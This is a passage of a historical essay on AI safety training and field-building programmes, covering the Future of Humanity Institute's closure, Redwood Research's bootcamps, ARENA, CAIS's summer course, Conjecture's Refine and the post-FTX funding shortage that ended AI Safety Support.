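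According to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the largest items in the funding included hiring for Cotton-Barratt's training programme and retaining and attracting staff in biosecurity and AI governance. By September 2019 the donors had committed about $12.1 million (roughly £9 million at the time), with the remainder conditional on successful hiring.

FHI could therefore collect the full sum only by adding staff, and every new post had to go through the administration of a philosophy faculty. FHI grew from three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. If that figure includes the 19 scholars, they made up almost half of the staff. Because scholars had two-year contracts, FHI had to keep recruiting to stay the same size.

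The administration was slow even with small sums. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI staff joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing that many emails.

Open Philanthropy nonetheless recommended two more grants in May 2020, totalling £1,298,023, to hire future scholars, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*. If the grants were for the eight places planned for the third round, they came to about £81,000 per scholar per year over two years, probably enough for a salary and overheads.

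### The freeze and the last cohort

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute says that the faculty "imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring" starting in 2020. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020, writes that it covered new research scholars as well as staff, and attributes it to the university rather than the faculty. Ough interviewed many former staff for the article, which appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy.

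The third cohort was almost certainly the last. Applicants had to return a trial task by 28 September 2020, and FHI planned to interview the finalists between 6 and 8 October, so it chose the cohort shortly before the freeze or just as it began. Afterwards, FHI still wrote on the programme's page that it expected applications to open in 2021, though it was less certain than usual about the date, partly because of the pandemic. Ough reports that FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions to the freeze, but there is no sign that any of them allowed a fourth cohort.

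FHI never announced the end of the programme. According to Sandberg, the institute lost the ability to update its website in 2022, so the notice about 2021 stayed up. The programme was therefore paused at first, and ended in practice as the third cohort's contracts ran out, which would have been in late 2022 or early 2023 if those scholars started within a few months of their interviews.

### The governance team leaves

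FHI's largest team worked on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should manage advanced AI. Allan Dafoe started the team in 2017, and it became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. It became independent in June 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

In 2021, GovAI attributed the spin-out to Dafoe's chance to take a senior post at the AI company DeepMind. The university said that Dafoe could not hold both jobs, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his position there. GovAI added that it had already been considering independence, partly because a nonprofit would have much less administration. Sandberg, however, wrote in his report that the team left to escape the faculty administration's restrictions.

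These accounts are compatible. Dafoe's new job seems to have determined when GovAI left, and the administrative burden made leaving more attractive. GovAI's announcement is better evidence of the timing because it was published when the group left. But several FHI staff needed the university's approval to work with the new organisation, which gave GovAI a reason to be polite. Sandberg wrote three years later, after the university had closed the institute.

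GovAI carried on largely as before, with the same main funder, much of the same team and offices in the same building as FHI. The Centre for Effective Altruism provided temporary fiscal sponsorship. By the end of 2021 GovAI had raised $3.8 million and was hiring research fellows, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, reported that leaving Oxford University had given it more flexibility in hiring and fundraising. GovAI said when it relaunched that it was still running a fellowship for junior researchers twice a year and planned to expand its field-building. This part of FHI's training therefore continued in a changed form, outside the university.

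### From freeze to closure

Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which Ough has read, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Cotton-Barratt meant the letter for FHI's staff and some of its allies, but it also reached the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meant and that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

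The freeze kept shrinking the institute because FHI could seldom replace people who left or finished their contracts. Tanya Singh, who held several senior administrative posts and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. By then FHI had as many staff as when Singh arrived in 2017. The faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours.

In January 2023 Bostrom published, and apologised for, an email from 1996 in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. During the suspension Bostrom could not contact his colleagues, who told Ough that the university would discuss FHI's future only with its director.

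Senior staff looked for ways to save the institute. They considered keeping Bostrom in charge of research and hiring a chief executive to manage everything else. They also discussed moving FHI to one of Oxford's colleges or the Faculty of Physics, or taking it out of the university. Staff were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued the connection. Some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of blocking the move to Physics, but Ough does not confirm this.

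In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university technician who had come to collect a computer. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

### Competing explanations

FHI's staff mostly blame the university's bureaucracy. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and a host too rigid for an institute that worked fast and often changed direction. The student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* that Bostrom complained of "pressure to conform". Everyone who gave these accounts had worked at FHI, and some had lost their jobs there, so their complaints should be discounted somewhat. The figure of 308 emails is better evidence because Carrick Flynn, who handled them, has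 confirmed it. He did so, and also wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it", in an online discussion of Sandberg's report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which the forum user Pablo (2024) opened under the same title.

Sandberg also blames FHI. He writes that it did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it made several serious mistakes by misjudging how other parts of the university would take a message. FHI had also kept an informal structure that suited a small group, and Sandberg thinks it "somewhat failed" to reorganise as it grew. These admissions are the most credible part of the report because they weaken its complaint about the faculty.

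Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI for four years and dealt with the faculty, went further in the same discussion. He expected that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship would turn out to be the largest cause of the closure. He also said that FHI had praised administrators for working absurd hours instead of fixing the causes, and that it could certainly have fixed the problem while he was there. Ó hÉigeartaigh left years before the freeze, so his account is good evidence of how the quarrel began but not of why the faculty acted in 2020.

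Ough's interviews suggest how the two sides annoyed each other. University officials reprimanded FHI staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the bill. These small disputes reflected a disagreement about what FHI was for. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By its last years FHI was larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

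Oxford's spokesperson told Cherwell that closing FHI had been a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers. The university told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on closure after doing so. Neither statement explains the freeze. The only specific reason comes from Bostrom, who says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with its decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The dates support the claim about the email, at least for the scholars programme, since the freeze began more than two years before the email became public.

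After the closure, an anonymous commenter on an online forum repeated gossip that much of the trouble came from FHI's attempts to grow through GovAI and the scholars programme. Both involved hiring many junior people, which the university supposedly disliked. Someone else who knew something of the events replied that this was misleading or at best a small part of the story. Nobody from the faculty has confirmed the gossip.

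The gossip fits some documented facts. The scholars programme had brought in 19 junior staff in two rounds, the 2018 grant paid for more hiring, and Sandberg says the faculty had limited capacity to process it. But the freeze also covered senior posts and fundraising, which a dislike of junior staff would not explain. The volume of hiring probably did more harm than the age of the people hired, in which case the scholars programme helped cause the conflict that ended it.

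Part of the blame must fall on FHI, because the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future, managed better in the same faculty and was still operating when FHI closed. Ough calls the Global Priorities Institute less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand. The two institutes also differed in size and leadership, so the comparison does not prove that a more tactful FHI would have survived.

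### Money that FHI could not spend

Sandberg writes that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent because the faculty could not process enough hires and then froze hiring. He gives no amount. A commenter on his report put FHI's holdings in 2020 at "at least ~£10m", but seems to have inferred the figure from Sandberg's own sentence. It probably overstates the cash FHI held, because part of the grant depended on hiring and the donors may never have paid it out. Sandberg also had an interest in making the faculty look wasteful. Still, the terms Good Ventures published support his basic point that FHI could not collect the rest of the money without new staff.

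A larger grant would therefore not have produced a fourth cohort. FHI already had money for scholars when the freeze began, but it was not allowed to hire them. Permission to hire would probably have been enough in 2021. The programme had drawn 250 applicants to its second round, its founder stayed until August, and Max Daniel had just become one of its managers. FHI and Open Philanthropy had shown no sign of losing confidence in it.

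The other causes came later or followed from the conflict. Once Cotton-Barratt had left, a revival would have needed a new leader as well as permission. The programme would also have run short of money eventually, but only because the faculty had banned fundraising. The administrators were severely exhausted, and Flynn wrote that some of them had damaged their health and family lives. But much of their work was getting appointments and payments through the university, so their exhaustion was largely an effect of the conflict.

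The same obstacle stopped other work. In 2020, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to extend a COVID-19 forecasting project he ran to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to pay outside software engineers. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020.

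## 2021 to 2023: Redwood's bootcamps and other programs that ran once or twice

Redwood Research, a new nonprofit in Berkeley, began its first project in mid-2021 with six or seven people and tried to double its technical staff every six months. It had $10 million from Open Philanthropy within its first year and, unlike the Future of Humanity Institute, which was shrinking under Oxford's hiring freeze, it did not answer to a university. Between January 2022 and January 2023, Redwood ran two bootcamps and a month-long research program for newcomers, then stopped running them. In 2022, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and Conjecture, a company in London, also ran programs that they never repeated.

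### Three weeks of building neural networks

Buck Shlegeris, who had taught MIRI's workshops for programmers before he helped start Redwood, took the idea for a bootcamp from his own training. At 19 he had moved to America to attend App Academy, a school that teaches web programming in a few months. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026), he and Greenblatt describe what impressed him there. Many of his classmates were trying to escape failing careers. They lived together on the floor of an office, programmed for most of the day, and could ask a neighbour when they got stuck. Shlegeris wanted the same intensity for people moving into AI safety.

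Redwood first ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January 2022, together with Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the LessWrong forum. According to their call for applicants, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, the organisers held it at Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley where staff from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and other groups also worked. Twenty-eight people took part, according to Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, which appeared four months later. In the podcast, Shlegeris recalled about 40 participants and a December start, but the earlier record is more reliable.

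In the first week, participants learned PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, by writing a small graphics program. They then built ResNet, an image-recognition network, layer by layer and loaded it with the weights of a trained copy. They also wrote their own version of part of PyTorch, including backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change during training. In the second week they built two language models, BERT and GPT-2. The third week covered reinforcement learning and ways to split training across several processors, and an optional fourth week was for projects. Participants worked in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, in addition to lectures and readings.

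The main curriculum contained almost nothing about alignment, which surprised some participants. Shlegeris argued that alignment research on neural networks takes the same skills as other work with them, so people might as well learn those skills first and apply them to alignment later. He also thought a course designed for machine learning jobs elsewhere would look much the same. The course therefore prepared graduates about as well to make AI systems more powerful as to make them safer, and Redwood relied on its selection process, which strongly favoured people who already wanted to work on alignment or other parts of effective altruism.

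Redwood paid for travel, housing and food, and paid the teaching assistants a salary. It published no total cost.

Redwood hired three of the 28 participants, made an offer to a fourth, and hired three of the teaching assistants. About two thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start a job yet, so only about nine were available. Redwood hired about 11% of all participants, far more than the 3% or 4% that MIRI hired from its workshops for programmers, even by a generous count. Some of the difference must come from the employers, since Redwood was growing much faster than MIRI had been. Redwood's three weeks of teaching also cost more per person than MIRI's four days.

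Shlegeris remembers hiring for Redwood as only about a third of the purpose. He also wanted alumni to do safety research elsewhere, or to do useful non-research work with a better understanding of machine learning. He mostly hoped to help people who already wanted such jobs, but at least one participant changed his mind. A young trader at a well-known firm told the organisers he was very unlikely to give up his salary for AI safety, and he now does safety work at an AI company. Shlegeris thinks perhaps a majority of the alumni now work on AI safety, though he concedes that many would have done so without the bootcamp. He has not published a list that would let others check. The best outside evidence comes from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. One of its staff wrote in 2023 that Redwood's programs and hiring rounds had been its largest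 single source of recruits, providing three employees and two people on trial. The same person disclosed being a close friend of people at Redwood.

Redwood planned about 40 places for its August 2022 bootcamp. Participants rated their likelihood of recommending MLAB to a friend or colleague at 9.2 out of 10 on average. A count of hires has been published for the January cohort but not for the August one.

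### A month of research by beginners

The August rating appeared in the announcement of Redwood's next program. In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) invited 30 to 50 people to Berkeley that winter for at least a month. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside a neural network produce a given behaviour. Redwood's researchers had recently done this for one small ability of GPT-2, identifying from the start of a sentence which of two people is receiving something. They wanted many more such explanations, and thought dozens of people working in parallel could produce them.

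Checking the work of that many beginners would normally have overwhelmed the staff. Redwood hoped to avoid this with causal scrubbing, a method it had just developed. A researcher states precisely which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and how, and the method derives many tests from that statement. A wrong explanation should fail some of them. Passing the tests does not prove an explanation right, but they give reviewers a common standard. Redwood required causal scrubbing for all serious results that participants submitted.

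The first week resembled MLAB, with pairs of participants working through prepared exercises that reproduced Redwood's findings. They then split into small groups, each studying a model behaviour. Participants did not need interpretability experience. Redwood paid them for their time and covered housing and travel.

Shlegeris wrote in the announcement that he expected the research to be worth the money and probably the organisers' time. But he called the program "a pretty weird thing to do", and said the decision to run it rested partly on "more boring" considerations, such as training people and learning to manage large projects. He also warned that Redwood had chosen the behaviours it had explained so far because they were easy. Early work on a more ordinary behaviour, how a model chooses between "is" and "was", suggested that the choice depended on a huge number of small effects.

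There is little public record of what REMIX produced. Redwood Research still has a page about the program, which states its aims and notes that it ran "for the first time" in the winter of 2022–23, but gives no results. In March 2023, anonymous critics published a long review of Redwood, based partly on conversations with current and former staff. They wrote that many REMIX projects had received too little mentorship and had failed in ways a more experienced person could have predicted. They also wrote that Redwood had by then decided to drop this line of research within about six months, and asked whether the program had been justified even on optimistic assumptions.

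The critics agreed that MLAB was well regarded, and even suggested that Redwood could use its success to recruit more experienced engineers. But they worried about how much one young organisation controlled entry to the field. Redwood ran both the bootcamp and the Constellation office, where newcomers met employers and funders, and Open Philanthropy's staff worked in the same building. Several people told the critics that they felt pressure there to conform or to defer to senior people. Redwood sent corrections to a draft and disputed the claim that its leaders did not see work culture as a priority. Claims from unnamed people are hard to weigh, and the woman from ARC Evals replied that she had never felt any need to defer. But the complaint about mentorship fits what Redwood's leaders have since said about their own inexperience in those years.

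### Why Redwood stopped

Redwood does not seem to have published a reason for ending either program. When a reader asked in October 2022 whether REMIX was replacing MLAB, Nadeau answered, "No concrete plans one way or the other." In the podcast, Shlegeris calls MLAB pretty successful but doesn't explain why it ended. The reasons have to be inferred from what else was happening at Redwood.

Redwood probably didn't repeat REMIX because it no longer wanted to do the work that the program trained people for. During 2023 it gave up interpretability as its main subject and turned to methods of keeping AI systems under control even if they work against their developers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had come to Redwood to write and teach course material for MLAB, says he and Shlegeris were already much more pessimistic about interpretability before REMIX began. Shlegeris remembers walking around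 the empty classroom during a week in December 2022 when the participants were on holiday, wondering whether the research made sense. These accounts are credible because it is embarrassing to admit that Redwood brought dozens of people to Berkeley for research its leaders were losing faith in.

That does not explain the end of MLAB, which taught skills useful for almost any research on neural networks. The loss of expected money does not explain it very well either. Redwood never received a $6.6 million grant from the FTX Future Fund because FTX collapsed in November 2022. But the same critics' review counted $20 million from Open Philanthropy, about a third of it for the Constellation office. REMIX went ahead in the weeks after the collapse, with paid participants and free housing. Shlegeris and Greenblatt talk at length about why Redwood became smaller and do not blame a shortage of funds.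 Replacing the FTX money would have let Redwood operate for longer, but its leaders would have had the same doubts about expansion.

Redwood's shrinking staff mattered more. It had about 20 people in mid-2022, including interns. Some were temporary. Others left when the projects they cared about ended, or because Shlegeris was not confident that they would work out. When Redwood finished its first paper on control, in late 2023, it had four full-time staff, and later two. For a while its leaders considered closing it and joining AI companies. Four researchers can't easily teach 40 people for three weeks, and preparing the course takes longer than teaching it. Even when the staff was larger, teaching and research had competed for the same people. Greenblatt, for example, came to teach but soon moved to research.

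The critics also reported a high rate of burnout at Redwood. Nobody has linked this to the bootcamps, though the two would be hard to separate with so few people left.

The timing suggests that Redwood did not originally stop because others could teach the course. When Nadeau said there were no concrete plans, the main substitute, a program in London, was only getting started. Its first round had five full-time participants, too few to replace a bootcamp of 40. By the summer of 2023 the London program was much stronger, which probably made it easier for Redwood not to return. Redwood grew again, to 12 full-time employees by the time Shlegeris and Greenblatt recorded their conversation, and it used the new capacity to take interns and supervise MATS fellows instead of reviving MLAB.

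Redwood most likely stopped running MLAB because its strategy changed. MLAB was part of a plan for rapid growth, made when money and applicants seemed plentiful, and Redwood's leaders later saw that growth as a mistake. After that, Redwood did not have enough staff to run a bootcamp, and there is no sign that it looked for an outside organiser. A third MLAB would have been feasible with a good organiser and hired teachers, since other people were soon running something very similar.

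### Oxford and ARENA

The MLAB curriculum was not public in May 2022, when a reader asked for it to start an unofficial version in Finland. In September 2023 a group in Oxford used the curriculum and the MLAB name. Rio P, one of the organisers, announced a course from 23 September to 7 October for just under ten people, with two or three teaching assistants. The organisers cut the syllabus to ten days. They kept the graphics exercise, ResNet, backpropagation, GPT, interpretability and reinforcement learning, and dropped the material on splitting training across processors. Most of the exercises could run on an ordinary computer. The organisers offered housing but paid for travel only within the United Kingdom, so the course must have cost a small fraction of what Redwood spent.

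The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) in London was a longer-lasting successor. O'Rourke and McDougall's report on its second round, *ARENA 2.0*, names Redwood's bootcamp as one of the program's main sources, along with a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton. One of ARENA's organisers had attended MLAB in August 2022 and then quit a job to work on alignment full-time. Like MLAB, ARENA relied on exercises and pair programming. The second round ran for six weeks, twice as long as MLAB, from 22 May to 30 June 2023, and ended with an independent project. Of the 16 participants who answered the final survey, 14 strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job. The best-rated chapter covered transformers and interpretability, the subject Redwood was then abandoning. Much of it came from open teaching material by Neel Nanda,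 an interpretability researcher, but the organisers thought the chapter took up too much of the course.

ARENA had taken over MLAB's approach, so it faced the same objection, which MLAB had left unanswered. One reader of the report commented that ARENA sounded as if it had trained potential capabilities researchers, meaning people who make AI more powerful. The organisers replied that they chose people already committed to alignment, that every participant had picked a project related to it, and that the median participant put their chance of a career in technical safety above 70%. A participant then wrote that working on capabilities the next year was a real possibility because safety funding had become so scarce. Participants' intentions at the end of a bootcamp are weak evidence of what jobs they will have two years later, and in 2023 there were not enough safety jobs for the people these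 programs trained.

The organisers had doubts about repeating ARENA too. They called the second round quite expensive and planned to save money by moving into the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office. That seems to have worked, because ARENA was still running in 2026. According to ARENA, the 29 in-person participants in the January and February round rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, and the 26 in the May and June round rated theirs at 8.8. The organisers announced a ninth round of four to five weeks for 5 October to 6 November. By then, according to ARENA, alumni had gone on to the MATS fellowship, METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, among other places.

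Each of these cohorts is about the size of Redwood's in January 2022, and three a year is more than Redwood ever ran. ARENA is a successor to MLAB rather than the same program under another name, since neither Redwood nor its staff organised it and it combined several sources. Redwood's own bootcamp ended, though Redwood never officially said more than that it was undecided about running another.

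### Machine Learning Safety Scholars

The Center for AI Safety tried to reach people at an earlier stage with Machine Learning Safety Scholars, a full-time online course held in the summer of 2022, mostly for undergraduates. It covered machine learning for two weeks, deep learning for three and safety for three, followed by an optional project. Students received $4,500 for nine weeks, or $4,000 if they skipped the project. More than 450 people applied, the center admitted just over 100, and 63 graduated.

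Woodside, who managed the program, wrote the most thorough retrospective of any program in this group, mostly about what went wrong. Forty-one students dropped out. The most common reasons were personal or family trouble and wanting to spend the time on something else. Many had also assumed the center was exaggerating when it warned them to expect 30 to 40 hours of work a week. The odds of dropping out were about five and a half times as high for women as for men, though the estimate is rough because there were so few women. Deadlines fell a week after the material, so students put off each week's work until the next. In discussion groups without a teacher, people often kept their cameras and microphones off.

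The staff also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, nearly one in five of those admitted. According to the report, Woodside had naively assumed that people involved in effective altruism would not cheat. At least two students appeared to have enrolled for the stipend, intending to copy all their work. Woodside still defended the stipends, because most graduates said they would not have taken part without one. Students cheat when they are desperate, so other programs should offer spare late days and explain their rules in advance.

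In an anonymous survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. Every graduate answered because the center made the survey a condition of the final stipend, but it did not cover the 41 people who left before finishing. Woodside planned to ask the graduates in the spring what they had gone on to do, and called that the real test.

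Woodside expected the program to continue and wrote that the next one could be even better. In the report, Woodside thanks the FTX Future Fund's regranting program, which had paid for the course, and expresses no concern about the fund, so the report was probably finished before FTX collapsed. Instead of a second summer program, the Center for AI Safety offered Intro to ML Safety in early 2023, an online course that took five hours a week for eight weeks. It involved about an eighth of the work of the summer program and was for people with a background in deep learning. It did not serve the students who had most needed the summer program, those who had not yet learned the basics and could not give up a summer without pay.

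The center doesn't seem to have explained the change. The obvious cause is the loss of the funder. If the old grant alone had been restored, the program would probably have run again, since its manager wanted to repeat it and had a list of improvements ready. But the center had other money, including about $5 million from Open Philanthropy, and could presumably have paid for a second summer if it had put one ahead of its other work. It also had reasons not to. According to the retrospective, students had struggled so much with deep learning that they spent about two weeks on safety instead of three. The short course avoided this problem by leaving deep learning out. Lack of money probably stopped the summer program, and the center's judgement about what to teach determined what came after it.

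### Refine, and what a single run can show

Conjecture's program, Refine, was for conceptual researchers, who work on the theory of the alignment problem. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, argued in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that newcomers wrongly believed they had to master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning before they could contribute. The larger obstacle was a lack of feedback. Established researchers got little comment on what they published and beginners got almost none, which made it hard to stay motivated or to know whether the work was relevant. Refine was an incubator meant to provide that feedback. Shimi wanted independent researchers with new research agendas rather than more people working on existing ones.

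Refine ran one cohort, which finished in the autumn of 2022. A few weeks later, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi announced that no other was planned for the foreseeable future. He gave three reasons. He thought a program that really aimed at Refine's stated target would take more effort. He also thought that SERI MATS, as the MATS fellowship was then called, was doing a great job of increasing the number of conceptual researchers and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. The third reason concerned his own work at Conjecture.

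This is a clear statement that the strategy had changed, and there is little reason to doubt it. It appeared within weeks, includes an admission that the program had not been designed well enough for its purpose, and directs future applicants to somebody else's program. Shimi was still working at Conjecture, which may have made him kinder about the company than about himself. Another researcher who discussed Refine with him thought he was judging it too harshly, because even a perfectly run program would rarely produce a truly new direction and most of its successes would be variations on existing approaches. The researcher agreed that Refine had been too short, but pointed out that a longer program would demand far more of whoever ran it.

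By Shimi's own account, Refine fell short at producing new research agendas. It worked quite well as a trial, though, because he set the target beforehand, measured the result against it, published the answer quickly and did not run the program for another year after he stopped believing in the format.

The summer course looks more like an interrupted experiment than a finished one, because Woodside was improving a program that was supposed to continue. Others could still use its lessons about cheating and deadlines. MLAB, by contrast, had already produced favourable results when Redwood dropped it, and other people acted on them.

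Redwood called REMIX an experiment, and one of the stated aims was to practise running a large research collaboration so that the lessons would be useful "to us or others". There is no published account of how the collaboration went, including how many groups formed, how many explanations survived causal scrubbing, or how much staff time the participants took up.

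## The 2022 FTX collapse and the 2023 funding shortage: AI Safety Support and AI Safety Camp

The FTX Future Fund had funded the Center for AI Safety's summer course, but the center could carry on without the fund because it had other backers. Two smaller organisations, AI Safety Support and AI Safety Camp, had received almost half of their money from the fund. A year after FTX collapsed, AI Safety Support had stopped, and AI Safety Camp was preparing a round for more than 100 people but had no money for salaries.

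### Promised money and frozen money

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 after its customers tried to withdraw money it did not have. The exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had been giving away their wealth through the Future Fund. According to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), the fund's staff resigned on 10 November in an open letter, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour "many committed grants".

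Organisations still waiting for a payment lost it, as Redwood did. Those that already had the money risked a clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate demands the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy. US law lets an estate pursue some gifts made in the two years before it filed, and the Future Fund was less than a year old, so all its grants fell within that period. A small charity that spent its grant and then lost a clawback claim would have had to raise the same sum again, so it was safer to leave the money in the bank.

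According to the EA Forum wiki, AI Safety Support had received $425,000 by July 2022, of which $200,000 (47%) came from the Future Fund. The wiki's entry for AI Safety Camp lists $600,000, including $290,000 (48%) from the Future Fund. These totals cover several years of grants, so the share of current income at risk was probably higher.

Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, later wrote that in early 2023 the camp asked Open Philanthropy to replace its FTX money and got nothing. Ellen knew of at least one other field-building organisation that had asked and also got nothing.

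### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

The LTFF was the natural place to try next, because anyone could apply at any time for almost any kind of project. It was already struggling with the volume of applications. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) reports that the fund received 211 in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Its grants rose from 34, worth about $1.3 million, to 263, worth about $9.1 million. Bergal, the fund's outgoing chair, also had a job at Open Philanthropy, and the other managers gave the fund perhaps three to ten hours a week alongside their own jobs.

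After Bergal became chair in 2021, the fund replaced its three yearly rounds with rolling applications, which let in far more people and gave the managers many more deadlines to track. FTX did not cause most of that growth, but its collapse brought further applicants and made each decision harder, since rejected projects had fewer other funders to turn to. Dealing with the collapse also took nearly all of at least one manager's time. The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 heard back in 29 days, but the fund's overall average was 54 days, so some people must have waited many months. Bergal apologised to them and accepted much of the blame, which is a good reason to trust her account.

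The fund was also running out of money, partly for a reason unrelated to FTX. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of the fund's money in 2022. In 2023 the two organisations decided to separate, because the fund wanted more independence and Open Philanthropy wanted less risk to its reputation. Open Philanthropy replaced its regular grants with a temporary offer to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Other donations were low that year, which the fund's managers blamed mostly on FTX and partly on falling prices for technology shares and cryptocurrencies. In August 2023 the managers wanted to spend $6.2 million over the next six months and expected to receive $2.1 million, including the match.

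After November 2022 the fund's managers twice raised the standard for applications, the second time because they were worried about its own cash. As a result, they could no longer fund some projects that they would once have funded. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, explained that the managers were holding these applications while they waited for money or tried to interest other funders. Because of the shortage, he had also put fundraising ahead of answering applicants. When a reader pointed out that the fund's website still promised a reply within eight weeks and asked for a proper plan to fix the problem, Zhang agreed that the criticism was fair.

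Referring applicants to Open Philanthropy did not help much, because it had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants and did not want to commit to evaluating applications the LTFF could not afford to fund. The LTFF's chair worked at Open Philanthropy, but this made less difference than an outsider might have expected.

At the end of August 2023, the managers published an appeal explaining the shortage. By 13 September they had raised about $1.1 million, worth $3.3 million with the match, and Zhang no longer considered the fund badly short of money for the next six months. The money came about two months too late for AI Safety Support. According to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), donors had used up the whole match by 21 December.

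### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support grew out of conversations at AI Safety Camp. Linda Linsefors, a physicist who had started the camp, founded it with JJ Hepburn, who ran it through an Australian charity of the same name. People who wanted to enter the field could talk to someone there about what to read and whom to meet, but it did not teach a course or run cohorts. It published a newsletter and a long page of links, hosted a Slack community, and offered free health coaching and fiscal sponsorship.

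These services mattered most to people who lived far from Berkeley, Oxford or London and knew nobody in the field. The services' effects are hard to measure, because someone who had one useful conversation and took a research job two years later would probably be counted in the statistics of whatever fellowship they did in between.

In 2021 Linsefors and Hepburn applied together to the LTFF, which agreed to pay Hepburn's salary but not Linsefors's. By her own account, this hurt Linsefors so much that she left AI safety for a year. AI Safety Support therefore lost one of its two founders before FTX collapsed, and probably depended more on Hepburn.

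In July 2023 Hepburn announced that AI Safety Support was on "an indefinite pause". It had already been inactive for some time. Hepburn wrote that a lack of funding was only part of the reason, and that offers of money were not welcome. The charity would continue to support several other projects, and someone else might reopen the service one day.

Readers asked whether exhaustion or lack of money had caused the closure. "Yes, burnt out. Yes, lack of funds," Hepburn replied, explaining that the money had run out while the LTFF was still considering an application. By then Hepburn did not want to be running the organisation the next time it needed funding, even if somebody paid for it in full. Another commenter disagreed, writing that as far as they knew the closure was entirely due to lack of funds, and that people who don't get paid tend to leave.

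Hepburn's version deserves more weight because it is first-hand and because Hepburn acted on it. Asked whether AI Safety Support had tried Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, Hepburn answered that funding wouldn't help at this point, so lack of money was not the only obstacle. But the commenter was probably right about the order of events. Nothing suggests that Hepburn planned to leave before the application stalled, and months of unpaid waiting could have worn Hepburn out.

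If the LTFF had approved funding in the spring of 2023, Hepburn would probably have kept the service open for another year and then handed it over or closed it. Without a grant, the service would have stayed closed even if a new organiser had appeared in July. Lack of money was therefore the immediate cause of the closure, and exhaustion made it permanent. Nobody seems to have taken up the invitation to reopen the service.

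### What a donor could learn from silence

A few weeks before the announcement, Hepburn had been talking to someone rich enough to fund AI Safety Support alone for a year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided whether to fund it. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money, and so took the delay as a sign that its managers had doubts about the project. A few days after announcing the pause, Hepburn learned that the fund had delayed because it was low on money. Hepburn reasoned that the fund would already have rejected a project below its normal standard.

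Some invented numbers make the donor's inference easier to follow. Suppose the donor begins with a probability of 0.7 that the project is good. The donor believes that a fund with enough money is slow to decide on 30% of good projects and 60% of bad ones, because managers argue longest about doubtful cases. Out of 100 projects like this one, 70 are good and 21 of those wait. The other 30 are bad and 18 of those wait. Of the 39 that wait, 21 are good, so the probability has fallen to 21/39, or about 0.54. In one line:

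0.7 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.54

A donor who wanted to be at least 60% sure would now refuse. But a donor who knew that the fund was out of money would expect every project to wait, good or bad, so the delay would leave the probability at 0.7. The first donor also reasoned soundly, but from a false belief about how much money the fund had.

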